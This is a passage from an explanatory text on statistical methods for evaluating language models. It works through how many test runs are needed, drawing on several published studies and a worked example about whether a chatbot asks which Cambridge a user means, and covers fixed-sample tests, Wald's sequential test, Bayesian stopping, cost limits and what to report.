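So three runs are enough for the average over 645 programs, but not for a single program unless the model's judgments of it vary little between runs. The one-point margin also covers only the consistency of the judgments, not their accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged roughly 63% of the programs correctly with the study's method. If the 645 programs are treated as a sample of contest programs in general, the choice of programs alone gives that figure a margin of error of more than four points at 98% confidence, however many times the model judges each program.

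### Curves that level off

In two other studies, researchers chose the number of runs by plotting an estimate against it and looking for the point where the curve flattened.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured how much a model's answers change when an irrelevant sentence comes before the question. For example, they put a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. For each question they collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. Their plot levelled off after about 20 answers, and they used 30 to be safe. They didn't state how large an error they would accept.

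A plot of the running average of a model's answers can flatten long before the average is accurate. The 21st answer can move the average by at most 1/21, or about five percentage points, so the curve will look flat at 20 answers whatever the model does. But if the model gives a particular answer half the time, the rate measured from 20 answers has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

Even with 30 answers in each condition, the difference between two rates near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points. At that precision, only a very large effect of the castle sentence on a single question would be detectable. These errors mostly cancel out when averaged over the hundreds of questions in a benchmark.

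Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate photographs of university lecture boards from 1 to 10. To find out how many ratings were needed for a reliable average score for each image, they had the model rate one image 5,000 times and drew random subsets of different sizes. The error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of ratings, and they judged that it stopped falling noticeably at around 50 ratings.

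A $1/\sqrt{N}$ curve has no natural stopping point, since four times as many runs always halve the error. In the published scores, the image got a 9 for readability in 4,324 runs and an 8 in the other 676, a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard error of the average is then 0.20 after three runs, 0.05 after 50 and 0.024 after 200. Whether the 0.05 from 50 runs is small enough depends on how close together the boards' scores are.

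The researchers also considered that image high quality. Using an earlier version of the instructions, they had the model rate two boards 500 times each. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.48 for the better board and 0.75 for the worse one, so the worse one needed about two and a half times as many runs for the same precision.

The study probably didn't need 50 runs per image for its main results. Hirschenberger and colleagues compared student surveys with the average score for each course, and a course had about 47 images. With three runs per image and a standard deviation of 0.75, chance variation between runs would add an error of only about 0.06 to a course's average. Three runs would have required about 8,000 ratings instead of 132,000.

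A larger problem, which more runs would not have fixed, was that Claude agreed with human raters on readability less than they agreed with each other. Its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the average of four human raters, while each rater's correlation with the other three averaged 0.45. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that covers how to choose the number of test items and raters, warns that this kind of analysis does not detect systematic bias.

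### Eight runs, or more than 32

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), from the search company You.com, measured consistency by estimating the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. This is the correlation between repeated runs, called $r$ in the previous section. The paper found that the estimate became stable after 8 to 16 runs per task on structured tasks, but that complex reasoning needed at least 32.

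In their main experiments, they ran most agents 64 times on each question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and many steps, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly, with a correlation of 0.30. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, with a correlation of 0.63. About 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results therefore came from differences between runs, which helps explain why it takes so many runs to estimate the correlation precisely.

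The hardest level has only 26 questions, which limits how much more runs can help. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for the correlation. By the standard large-sample formula, which is rough for pass-or-fail results, the standard error for GPT-4o can't fall below about 0.06 with 26 questions, even with unlimited runs. Reaching 0.03 would take about 100 questions. An estimate that is stable after 32 runs is presumably close to the value for those 26 questions, which may differ from the value for similar questions. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of limit for a benchmark score when they calculated that unlimited repeats would add little.

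| Study | Runs | What the runs estimate | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouras and colleagues | 3 | Average consistency over 645 programs | Margin of one point at 98% confidence |
| Wu and colleagues | 30 | The answers a model gives to a question | Curve flat after about 20 |
| Hirschenberger and colleagues | 50 | Average score of one image | Curve nearly flat |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | 8 to 16, or at least 32 | Correlation between runs of a task | Estimate stops changing |

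None of these numbers fits Ana and Ben's case. They have one request, and they need a decision more than a precise rate.

### Working backwards from the mistakes

Ana and Ben can calculate their own number of sessions if they first agree on two success rates and two risks. The verdict should be no at the lower rate and yes at the higher one. The risks are the chances they will accept of a false yes at the lower rate and a false no at the higher rate.

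Suppose they choose rates of 0.5 and 0.8, and accept a 5% risk of a false yes and a 20% risk of a false no. For any number of sessions $n$ and pass mark $c$, the chance of a yes at success rate $p$ is

$$\sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

They can then try larger values of $n$ until some pass mark meets both limits. The first that works is 13 successes in 18 sessions. A chatbot that asks half the time passes 4.8% of the time, and one that asks 80% of the time passes 87% of the time. Twelve in 16 narrowly fails, with pass rates of 3.8% and 79.8%. A majority of three would pass the better chatbot slightly more often, 90% of the time, but it would also pass the other one 50% of the time, which is ten times the limit.

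Most textbooks give a quicker formula that replaces the exact probabilities with a bell curve:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}}{0.8-0.5}\right)^2 = 14.9$$

The 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 20% risks. The formula suggests 15 sessions, but no pass mark out of 15 keeps both risks within these limits. A mark of 11 gives too many false passes (5.9%), and a mark of 12 passes the good chatbot only 65% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues, whose simulations showed how often bell-curve intervals miss the true rate, warn against relying on the approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. For numbers this small, a spreadsheet can quickly do the exact calculation.

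The number of sessions depends mostly on how far apart the two rates are. The table keeps the low rate at 0.5 and uses the same two limits.

| High rate | Smallest test | False yes at 0.5 | True yes at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 in 8 | 3.5% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 13 in 18 | 4.8% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 24 in 37 | 4.9% | 81% |

If the high rate were 0.6, the test would need about 160 sessions. Three sessions are enough if the two rates are far enough apart. Requiring at least two successes in three meets both limits for rates of 0.13 and 0.72, and requiring three successes meets them for rates of 0.36 and 0.93.

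No design can give a clear verdict for rates between the two chosen. For example, a chatbot that asks two-thirds of the time passes the 18-session test 41% of the time. By choosing 0.5 and 0.8, Ana and Ben accept either verdict for such a chatbot. If they can't, they need to choose rates that are closer together and run a longer test.

Ana's original claim also needs a comparison with the old version, which takes more sessions because both rates are unknown. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 with the same two risks takes somewhat more than 30 sessions with *each* version. If she wants the result to apply to more than one sentence about Cambridge, she should also spread the sessions over different requests, since sessions with the same wording tend to give similar results. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to estimate how many rewordings an evaluation needs.

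### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Fewer than eighteen sessions are often enough. If the chatbot fails in the first six, the other twelve are unnecessary. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that checks the evidence after every result and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Wald's test can stop while later results could still change the verdict, unlike a best-of-three that stops at 2–0, so its stopping points have to allow for that.

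Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* uses the likelihood ratio. With rates of 0.8 and 0.5, each success multiplies the ratio by $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and each failure multiplies it by $0.2/0.5=0.4$. If $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false yes and $\beta$ that of a false no, the test stops with a yes when the ratio reaches

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\frac{0.80}{0.05}=16$$

and with a no when it falls to

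$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}=\frac{0.20}{0.95}=0.21$$

Six successes in a row raise the ratio to 16.8, which is high enough to answer yes, while five raise it only to 10.5. Two failures in a row lower it to 0.16, which is low enough to answer no.

Ana and Ben can keep score by adding and subtracting instead of multiplying, because one failure cancels almost exactly two successes ($1.6^2\times0.4=1.024$). They start at 0, add 1 for each success, subtract 2 for each failure, and stop with a yes at 6 or a no at −4 or below. This gives the same verdicts as the exact ratio unless the test reaches 14 failures.

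Their two successes and one failure leave the score at 0, where it started, so the three sessions gave them almost no evidence about whether the rate is 0.8 or 0.5. If the chatbot kept repeating this pattern, the test would never end. They should therefore also agree on a maximum number of sessions and what happens if they reach it.

The scoring rule is simple enough to work out its error rates exactly.

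| True success rate | Yes with 13 in 18 | Yes with Wald's test | Average sessions in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 7.6 |
| 0.67 | 41% | 42% | 13.0 |
| 0.8 | 87% | 86% | 11.4 |

Wald's test makes mistakes about as often as the fixed test but needs far fewer sessions on average. One drawback is that the share of successes at the stopping point is a biased estimate of the success rate, as it is when a best-of-three stops at 2–0. Another is that someone has to score each session before starting the next, which is easy when checking whether the model asked a clarifying question but awkward if a panel of judges has to meet.

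### Starting from what each side believes

In a Bayesian test, Ana and Ben would state what they believe beforehand, update it after each session, and stop when the answer is probable enough for their purposes. Such a test has no fixed risks of a false yes or a false no. *Don't Pass@k* takes the same approach to ranking models.

With the uniform prior from earlier, Ana's two successes and one failure give a 69% probability that the chatbot usually asks. Four straight successes would have raised it to 97%, as would 13 successes in 18 sessions, which only just passes the fixed test.

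With this approach, testers who accept the prior can stop at any time and still interpret the result. But stopping as soon as the probability passes 95% doesn't limit false passes to 5%. A chatbot that asks exactly half the time will start with four straight successes, enough to pass, in 6.25% of tests, and it has more chances to pass if the test continues.

The number of sessions needed also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that the success rate is 0.8 and a 90% chance that it is 0.5. Six straight successes would be enough for a yes under Wald's rule, but they would raise Ben's 10% to only 65%. He would need 11 in a row to reach 95%.

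Estimating the rate as well as settling the bet takes many more sessions. If the rate is near one half, it takes about 95 sessions to get a 95% margin of error of plus or minus ten percentage points.

### When one run takes a day

This advice is easy to follow when testing a chatbot that replies in seconds. But an agent in ARIA's simulated worlds can work for 24 hours on one attempt, and researchers running such tests may reasonably object that 18 attempts are not feasible.

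Cost affects how many runs people use. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most agents 64 times per question, but ran an expensive research agent only eight times. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had models search for hidden solutions with a limited number of guesses. They repeated each fixed task 40 to 100 times, but didn't publish a calculation behind those figures. On one task, most of the smaller models got 100 runs and GPT-5 got 50, presumably because it costs more. The most capable models often get the fewest runs, even though their results are often the ones people care about most.

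The objection is weaker in some cases. At AISI's price of about $85 for a full simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.5, 18 runs would cost around $1,500. If time matters more than money, the fixed test can be the better choice. Eighteen day-long runs in parallel finish in a day, while Wald's test would take 11 days on average for a model with a rate of 0.8 if the runs had to be done one after another.

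When more runs are impossible, a small test is still worth doing if the claim is modest enough. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs support a rate above about 37%, and two in three support only a rate above about 13%. That is enough to reject the claim that the model almost never shows the behaviour, which may be all that a decision requires.

The acceptable risk of error, and so the number of runs, should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If Ana is wrong about whether a chatbot asks which Cambridge someone means, she loses a small bet. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability would want a lower risk of a false no than the 20% in the example, and would need more runs to get it. If the budget doesn't allow them, the evaluator can report that three attempts failed and that success rates up to 63% remain possible, but calling the model incapable on that evidence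 would hide the risk.

### What to write down after three sessions

A report on three sessions can be short, but it should include:

- the claim and the resolution rule, and whether the testers fixed both before the first session
- the model version, the date, the exact wording of the request, the temperature if known, the tools, and whether memory was on
- what counted as a success, who scored the replies, and whether the scorer had a stake in the result
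- the result of every session in order, including any that the testers discarded, stopped early or ran as practice
- the count, with an interval and the name of the method behind it
- the results for the old version under the same conditions, if the claim is about a change

The report should include the full replies so that readers can dispute the scoring. Most items take only a few words, and leaving one out can change what the result means. Reporting discarded sessions matters most, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the three sessions were the only ones run or the best three of nine.

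Ana's report might read: "We asked 'How do I get to Cambridge from the airport?' in three new conversations, with memory off and the default settings. The chatbot asked which Cambridge we meant in two of them and gave directions from Stansted in the other. We hadn't agreed whether 'best of three' meant a majority or at least one success, but the result passes either way. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 9% to 99%. We didn't test the old version, so we don't know whether the update changed anything."
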